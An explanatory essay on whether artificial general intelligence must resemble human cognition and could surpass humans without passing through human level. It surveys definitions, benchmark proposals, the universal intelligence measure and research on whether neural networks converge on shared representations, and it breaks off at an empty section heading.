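# Whether artificial general intelligence must resemble human cognition, and whether AI could bypass the human level

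## What human-level, human-like and superhuman mean

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle a broad range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess or translation program, which handles only one. Many definitions also require it to do these tasks at least as well as a person. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds people across virtually all cognitive domains. People often picture human intelligence as a stage between the two, which machines will reach and some time later surpass. Since the field began, however, a few writers have doubted that a capable machine would have to think as people do, or that it would match us before surpassing us.

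### Level and likeness

Much of the confusion arises because writers on AI often use "human-like" and "human-level" interchangeably. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define human-like intelligence as thinking by processes comparable to those people use, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as people do, by whatever means. They call the two "logically independent" because a machine can have either one without the other.

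A system can match or exceed human performance at a task without being human-like. A pocket calculator adds ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any accountant, but it works by switching binary digits through fixed circuits, whereas the accountant recalls memorised sums, carries digits and sometimes loses track. A system can also be human-like without reaching human-level performance. ACT-R is a long-running computer model of the mind that psychologists base on data about human behaviour and the brain. A simulation in ACT-R can reproduce the delays and mistakes of a child doing sums, which make it human-like but would also make it unsuitable for bookkeeping.

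An AI system can resemble humans in its outward behavior or in its internal processes. A chatbot may write like a person even though its underlying computation has little in common with a brain's. The cognitive architecture ACT-R is meant to model the internal processes of human thought, but it would not pass for a person in conversation.

"Human-level" is also imprecise, because people differ. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting what share of that sample the machine outperforms. Systems at the 50th and 99th percentiles are both within the human range, but in a subject such as mathematics the gap between them is very large. The human level is therefore better thought of as a range than as a single point. Burnell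 and colleagues also measure only what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will have processes people lack.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats generality and level of intelligence as two independent dimensions. For example, calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. "Superhuman" therefore describes performance at a particular task, and a system can be superhuman at one task and very poor at another. Superintelligence also requires breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. He deliberately left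 open whether it would be a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

People still disagree about which definition of AGI to adopt. In September 2026, OpenAI described AGI as possibly here or imminent with its model Astra. Musser points out that the field had reached AGI years earlier by some older definitions but still had not by others.

### How the machines learn

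Most of today's general systems start out as large language models. These are neural networks, very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave the token that came next a probability p, its error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over trillions of words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this seemingly narrow task is a special case, because predicting text well requires learning grammar and a great deal about the world.

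After this stage, a model does little except continue text. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers, human ratings, and problems to solve. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements increasingly come from this later stage, called post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts to make high-reward actions more likely. The reward can come from a game score, a person's rating, or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, as long as the attempt can be scored. In text prediction, by contrast, the target is always a word that was already written, usually by a person.

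Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. In a board game, both sides begin with nearly random moves, and moves that lead to wins become more likely. Because the opponent is a copy, it improves at the same rate, so the games never become too easy to learn from. The designers supply the rules and a way of telling who won, but they need no records of human games. The method suits contests with a clear winner, and it is much less obvious how to apply it to writing a good novel.

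### Where the ideas came from

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* gives a sample exchange in which the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after about thirty seconds, is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the mistake, it suits the game, because a machine that answered instantly and correctly would be easy to identify.

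Turing recognized that the imitation game has a weakness as a general test of intelligence. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Machines, similarly, might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game well anyway. On his view, success at the game is good evidence of intelligence, but failure is only weak evidence that a machine lacks it, since a highly capable machine that thinks differently from people could lose every round. In a 1951 talk, he said he expected machines to surpass us soon after they began to think.

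The statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of a superior machine. His "ultraintelligent machine" was one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (as quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations). This definition doesn't rely on the idea of a machine that merely equals humans. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would set off a feedback loop by designing even better machines.

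Good, however, was more conservative than Turing about how far machine intelligence could differ from human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that man would probably build it "in his own image". He declined to guess about later machines, which other machines would design. He was right that neural networks would matter, but engineers have developed them to their present capability with much less understanding of the brain than he thought necessary.

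The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do work in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. His criterion was whether they could replace people. He wrote that they might be modeled on the brain but need not be, and that they need not be conscious or have any competence their job does not require.

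Gubrud gave two reasons to doubt that machines would stop at the human level, or even pass through it. First, a machine with human reasoning would have other advantages from the start. It would not tire, it would have direct access to fast calculation and stored facts, and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he concluded. Second, real systems would probably be only roughly like people and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". He presented this as a realistic expectation and did not argue for it at length. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, he described the idea of a technological singularity in the usual way, with machines first reaching human-equivalent levels and then beginning to improve themselves.

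Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase, and it came into general use separately, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In "2002 or so" (Burnell and colleagues put it at 2001), Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on machines with broad abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel spread the term. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

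The book, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, describes AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, and being able to solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown to it when its makers created it. This description doesn't compare AGI with people, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in his conversation with Musser. Gubrud's definition did make that comparison, and definitions since the book popularized the term have varied in whether they include it.

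### Three senses of a bypass

AI would bypass the human level if it reached superhuman ability without first being human-like or human-level overall. This can mean at least three things, which concern how the system learns, what it is good at, and how fast it improves.

An AI makes a bypass in route if it learns without human examples. A system could do this by learning a game through self-play from the rules alone, whereas a language model starts by learning from human writing. This distinction matters because human examples might keep a system near the level of the people who supplied them, or lead it to adopt their habits.

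An AI bypasses the human level in profile if it never has a human mix of abilities. An ability profile lists a system's levels across many separate skills. Burnell and colleagues propose one with ten entries, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Suppose a machine beats 99 per cent of people at memory and 15 per cent at perception. Its average, 57, is like that of a slightly above-average adult, yet hardly any adult has that combination. Present systems are uneven in this way. According to heise online, general models can excel in complex settings and then fail to count objects. If a machine's weakest skill improves last, it will already be far ahead of people at most things by the time it matches them at everything, so it will never have been simply their equal.

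In a bypass in time, a machine passes through the human range so fast that human level is hardly a stage in its development. How fast the crossing must be depends on the purpose. Three weeks is long for a computer but very short for a legislature, and if those weeks fall between two rounds of testing, nobody outside the laboratory may see the machine at human level.

AI could bypass the human level in any one of these senses without the others. A machine that taught itself everything from scratch but took twenty years, with all its skills rising together from novice to average to expert, would bypass it only in route. A system that learned from human text and improved gradually over many years, but was always brilliant at some things and inept at others, would bypass it only in profile. One that learned from human text and had a balanced, fairly human set of abilities, but went from below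 the average adult to beyond the best experts in a month, would bypass it only in time. An argument for one sense therefore doesn't support the others, and a good deal of disagreement about whether AI will "skip" the human level comes from people using different senses.

### Resemblance and passing

Whether AGI must resemble human cognition and whether AI could surpass humans without first equalling them are separate questions, because a machine's resemblance to us doesn't in general determine whether it would pass through our level. An exact software copy of a human brain, running a thousand times faster than the original, would resemble us as closely as anything could, but from its first day it would do in a morning what takes a person more than a year of working days. A machine that works nothing like a human mind might spend decades at about the overall level of an average adult because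 its designers ran out of ideas or money.

So a discovery that language models represent the world much as brains do would be direct evidence about how closely they resemble us, but it would not settle whether they will stay at the human level for long. The designers of a machine that overtook every human expert within a week would learn something about timing and might still have no idea whether it thought as we do.

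## Whether AGI research should aim at human abilities

Many definitions of AGI use humans as the standard. Developers tend to improve whatever they measure, so if they test machines mainly on human abilities, they will probably build machines with those abilities and may neglect useful abilities that no person has.

### The case for a human yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses humans as the standard because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Without a second example, nobody can tell which human abilities general intelligence requires and which are accidents of evolution, so it is cautious to test for all of them.

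Human abilities are also unusually easy to measure. Psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests of memory, reasoning and other skills, and they know how scores vary across the population. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of AGI definitions. It rates the family based on these tests highly because the abilities are easy to measure and the comparison group is clear.

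Most of the work people want machines to do is work that people do now. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any major human ability will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield argues that lessons from human cognition will help researchers build more useful and effective systems. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that "useful" is a value judgement, since it depends on who is using the system and for what. A hospital that wants to find tumours in scans may not care whether the system can follow a conversation.

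### Two tests built on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from correlations between people's scores on many tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrower ones, such as induction. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the theory's physical and sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and formed ten components from the rest. Each component is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

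| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit alone won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
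| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what was recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so its scores mainly illustrate the method. The method gives no credit for ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a successor that proved important new theorems would score no higher there. The total therefore shows how much a system's weaknesses hold it back, but not how far its strengths exceed an adult's.

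*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) criticises the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage would earn nine points from the two components, although it could retain nothing from one session to the next. Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent, however well it does on other components.

Burnell and colleagues, who propose comparing machines with a sample of adults, also list ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network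 connections, but they recommend measuring it separately.

The adults in the sample would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The test questions would stay private so no model could learn the answers during training. An independent group would check the results. Burnell and colleagues consider it a significant weakness if a system scores below the human median in even one faculty. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample at everything tested.

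Even the median is a demanding standard if a machine must reach it in all ten faculties, because most adults do not. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would still be only one in eleven.

The two proposals also differ in how closely a machine must resemble us. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it has the underlying abilities that people have, and they are wary of broad tasks that it could solve by compensating for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and record only what it accomplishes. A language model that cannot remember yesterday's conversation but keeps notes and consults them might do well on memory by Burnell's standard and badly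 by Hendrycks's.

### The case against

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta. They think the usual view is circular because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. In their view, evolution specialised us for tasks that mattered to survival. They say Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs on ordinary computers play far better.

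In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test because programs can do things that no unaided person seems able to learn, such as estimating someone's age and predicting whether they smoke from a picture of the retina. Yampolskiy also imagines a company offering a human-level AI that, like most people, cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise your phone number.

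He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. Each optic nerve carries about a million fibres from the eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of a baby's optic nerves and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres' signals, always in the same way. No information would be lost, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well with that eye, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer does not depend on this arrangement, and would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled pictures. Building the arrangement into a network is still useful in practice, because it makes real images much easier to learn from.

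Yampolskiy also equates AGI with superintelligence, since a truly general agent could learn everything learnable, and says that this settles the debate about how fast AI will progress "from definitions". That doesn't follow, because a machine that can learn everything could still arrive a week or a century after a human-level one.

The computer scientists Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes compared AI with flight in the 1990s. Many early inventors tried to copy birds, often with flapping wings, but powered flight succeeded once engineers gave up imitation and studied lift, drag and control. An aeroplane really flies, even though it cannot land on a branch as a bird can. Ford and Hayes thought that AI researchers should likewise stop aiming to imitate people.

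The comparison with flight is a good reason to think that a machine can have an ability without copying the natural example of it, but it is less helpful for choosing a research target. Engineers could measure lift in a wind tunnel without reference to birds, and everyone could see whether an aircraft stayed up. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of intelligence that is independent of people, which is one reason they keep returning to human tests.

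Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that no fixed list of tests can cover an unlimited range of skills. They also argue that human scores are a poor guide to building superhuman systems, which can improve through self-play or large-scale search without imitating people.

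This target is closer to the usual ones than its name suggests. It still requires a machine to be able to learn everything people can do, and a machine that had learned all of it would be an AGI by most definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, and any answer will presumably refer to human interests. Comparing machines by learning speed still requires choosing tasks. If one machine learns card games in a minute and languages in a year, and another does the reverse, we cannot rank them until we decide how much each skill matters.

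Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform broad ones, because a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that the best system for that task would also be the best at folding laundry. Broad models have since done much expert work, though. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a broad model may contain specialised parts, which they allow for. But if a broad model's success can be credited to specialised parts inside it, it is hard to see what result would count against their prediction.

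### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had already said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that our impression of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

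Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he claimed that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that can be written as a step-by-step procedure. He also drew the opposite lesson from the chess example. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, and airliners too.

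Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Some arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that answers yes or no to every string of 60 binary digits must cover 2^60 cases, or about 10^18. Storing an arbitrary rule of this kind takes one bit per case, and the total number of bits is at least a thousand times the usual estimates of the number of connections in a human brain.

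Almost all of these rules, however, are patternless lists of answers that a machine could learn only by memorising them, and nobody would want it to. The same problem affects the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite. It states that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that this average treats all conceivable problems as equally important, whereas the problems that arise in our universe are far from a random selection.

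The reply about finite resources therefore refutes a claim Hassabis had not made, that people are universal. But his appeal to Turing machines is weak. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that solving a problem eventually may take little intelligence, since a system could simply try a vast number of solutions. Chess and airliners are better evidence for Hassabis, because people invented them with limited time and memory.

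Much of this dispute is about the meaning of words. Hassabis agrees that brains are partly specialised, and LeCun's group agrees that people can learn an impressive range of things. If both sides used "broad" for the human range and "universal" for all computable tasks, they could describe the brain in the same way. They would still disagree about whether to build one broad system or many specialists, whether to judge a machine by what it can do or by how fast it learns, and how soon AGI could arrive. Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026), but The Decoder later reported that he thought AGI possible within five years. LeCun has called predictions of AGI in a year or two delusional.

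### A measure that does not mention people

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. After surveying definitions by psychologists and others, they concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

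Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but most random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as people do when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

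Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simplest and 0.2 in the other two would get 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525. One that scored 0.4 in the simplest and 0.9 in the others would get 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375. The totals are almost equal, even though the first agent does well only in the simplest environment and the second does well only in the other two. A single total hides this difference, which is one reason some critics reject any single scale of intelligence, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* does.

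The weights also make complex environments nearly irrelevant to an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few that do not. If describing the tasks of a scientist or engineer takes long programs, an agent could fail at nearly all of them and lose very little of its score.

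Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure exactly, because it requires finding the shortest program for each environment. That requires knowing what every shorter program produces, and no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

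The measure also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which we count program lengths. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem, because a program written for one machine can run on another through a translator program of fixed length. But even a ten-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024 (2^10). Suppose a different machine swaps the weights of the two simplest environments in the toy case. The first agent's score then falls to 0.35 and the second's rises to 0.6625.

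Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it is built for one reference machine and scored with another. With a suitable machine, any computable strategy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, however foolish it seems to us.

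The reference machine thus determines which tasks matter most, a choice the measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the choice is unavoidable. On his account, a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, their probabilities, a way of scoring performance, and limits on resources such as time and memory. He shows that a small change in the probabilities can stop a system from counting as an AGI. In his view, a claim that something is an AGI is undefined rather than false if it doesn't specify the tasks, probabilities, scoring method, and resource limits.

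Majumdar rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ and nobody has agreed on a standard set of human tasks. This objection is strong against the bare phrase but weaker against a statement such as "this system outperforms half of a representative sample of adults on these tasks, with these tools". It also applies to superhuman adaptable intelligence, since someone has to decide which tasks are useful and how often they come up. Even Genewein and colleagues, who use the Legg–Hutter measure as an informal guide, suggest that anyone who finds its full set of tasks too broad could restrict it to those of present and future human interest. Human interests are a sensible basis for choosing tasks. Using them doesn't commit researchers to building a machine with human strengths and weaknesses, because people want many things done that they cannot do themselves.

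### Whether AGI has already arrived

If AGI need not resemble humans, it may already exist. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued this in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim in "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", published in *Noema* in 2023.

Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence as performing well across many domains. Erika Johnson of the same university reports their argument that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability, because we don't demand these of each other. They don't think inventing facts disqualifies language models, since people have false memories. Nor do they think a body is necessary, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text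 and synthetic speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models.

Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test at their university, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognised the actual people. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They hold that the best models have passed both tiers. The top tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they do not require because so few people make any. AI has since made progress there too. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion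 of fluids, can break down in finite time.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that skill with language is not enough. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Hawking could not have made the coffee, but he could have told someone else how to do it. The test is therefore better suited to measuring how well a machine adapts to an unfamiliar place than to measuring its physical ability, and a fair version would let the machine direct a person or a robot.

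Memory is a more serious objection. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 fall short of AGI, by the standard of a well-educated adult, in several abilities, above all long-term memory storage. Chen and his co-authors could answer with another human case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he still reasoned and conversed normally. Few people would deny that he had general intelligence. But he needed care for the rest of his life, so his case equally supports Reynolds's view that this one weakness matters more than a tenth of the total. A system with the same weakness could be intelligent in Chen and his co-authors' sense but unable to replace most workers.

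*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and doubts that they are asking the right question. The slip matters because people attach expectations about jobs, profits and risk to "AGI", and an argument about breadth does not address those expectations. Chen and his co-authors are aware of some of this, and say that commercial demands for perfect reliability have distorted the debate.

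Bergen says that language models "learned about the world through processes unlike human learning", and that researchers still cannot explain in detail how the models' abilities emerged.

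## Whether capable machines come to think like people

Language models learn differently from people, but they could still come to think in a similar way. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call resemblance in behaviour "outward familiarity" and resemblance in the underlying mechanisms "inward familiarity". The Turing test checks only for outward familiarity in conversation.

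Shared errors are usually better evidence that two systems think alike than shared correct answers are. Everyone who can add gets 12 for 7 + 5, whatever their method, but two pupils who both write 7 × 8 = 54 have probably gone wrong in the same way. Even so, matching errors aren't proof, because a program that looked up its answers in an enormous table of recorded human replies would repeat our mistakes without thinking the way we do.

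How closely a system's thinking resembles ours is also a matter of degree, and depends on such things as its speed, its rules of thumb, how much it does in parallel and how it checks itself for errors. A dog's mind is in most respects more familiar to us than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be stranger than either, because it shares neither our evolutionary history nor our biological needs.

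### One function, several mechanisms

Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different mechanisms can perform it, as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. Hilary Putnam applied the idea to minds in the 1960s. An octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours, so pain cannot be a particular state of a human brain.

Two mechanisms can differ in material or in procedure. A clerk and a computer that both do long multiplication follow the same procedure in different materials. An engineer with a slide rule follows a different procedure, adding logarithms to find the product. Whether machines think like people is mainly a question about procedure, since computers and brains are already known to differ in material.

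Multiple realisability means that a machine could match us without thinking as we do, but it leaves open how many other ways of thinking would work. A shared problem can determine the general form of a solution without determining its details. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved eyes separately, and both have a lens that focuses an image on a retina, because there are few good ways to form a sharp image. But our nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit the eye, while an octopus's run behind those cells and leave no blind spot.

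### Reasons to expect resemblance

Some researchers think a general mind has to develop in a body. In a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around a small carousel and pulled a second kitten along in a basket. Both saw much the same scene and spent the rest of their time in the dark. Only the walking kitten learned normally to guide its paws by sight and avoid a drop.

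It is harder to show that machines have the same need. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text treat colours as similar or different much as people see them. Patterns in text evidently carry some of the information people get from sight, though they may carry much less about how to balance a tray. Even if a machine does need a body, it need not be a human one. A warehouse robot with wheels, one arm and a laser rangefinder would have very different experiences from ours and might well form different concepts.

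A second argument is that systems facing the same problems will tend to reach similar solutions. Huh and colleagues reason that fewer representations of the world work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best option, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. If the brain faces the same tasks, it may have reached the same solution. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning applies only to systems that handle many tasks, since a program that only predicts protein shapes can take shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. The argument also assumes that the brain's solution is among the best, although evolution had to work with slow cells and an energy supply of about twenty watts.

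The most direct reason for AI to resemble human thinking is that language models learn from human writing. If most people misquote a famous line, a model that predicts text well will misquote it too. Post-training then uses human ratings to steer models towards answers that people like. Huh and colleagues concede that the wish to mimic human reasoning could make AI human-like "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". This kind of resemblance results from how companies currently build AI, and may weaken as they train models more on problems with checkable answers.

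### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows correspond to the pictures and text that the networks are trained on.

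A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. The numbers in one network have no fixed meaning in another, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions in a language model. If three of those ten captions belonged to the ten similar pictures, the item scored 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores, up to 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was a strong match or a poor one.

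They also gave a mathematical reason for convergence in an idealised world. Certain networks learn to make the similarity of two things, a and b, equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If cups and saucers each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is about 3.9. If every picture had exactly one description and every description exactly one picture, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Real pictures and descriptions do not pair up like this. A caption cannot fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

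Later tests found less convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons large networks can look alike by chance. Larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, so networks with more layers are more likely to score highly by chance. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. This reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for scores based on nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming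 more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they represent things.

Even that agreement may be coarse. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-neighbour test in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. With few pictures, both kinds of model may match a car with the only other car available, but with millions, the vision model may choose a car seen from the same angle while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. Agreement held steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, which is about the same share as ten pictures out of 1,024. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words. Vision and language models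 therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Training methods may also explain some of the agreement. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network whose versions learn exactly the same representation, apart from a rotation, even when they differ in size and training data. Most of the equally good solutions for this network lack that property, but the usual training algorithm happens to select ones that have it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise argues that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably. This weakens the argument from shared problems. If many solutions are equally good and a common algorithm selects one kind, brains that learn by another method may have arrived at a different kind.

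### Comparisons with the brain

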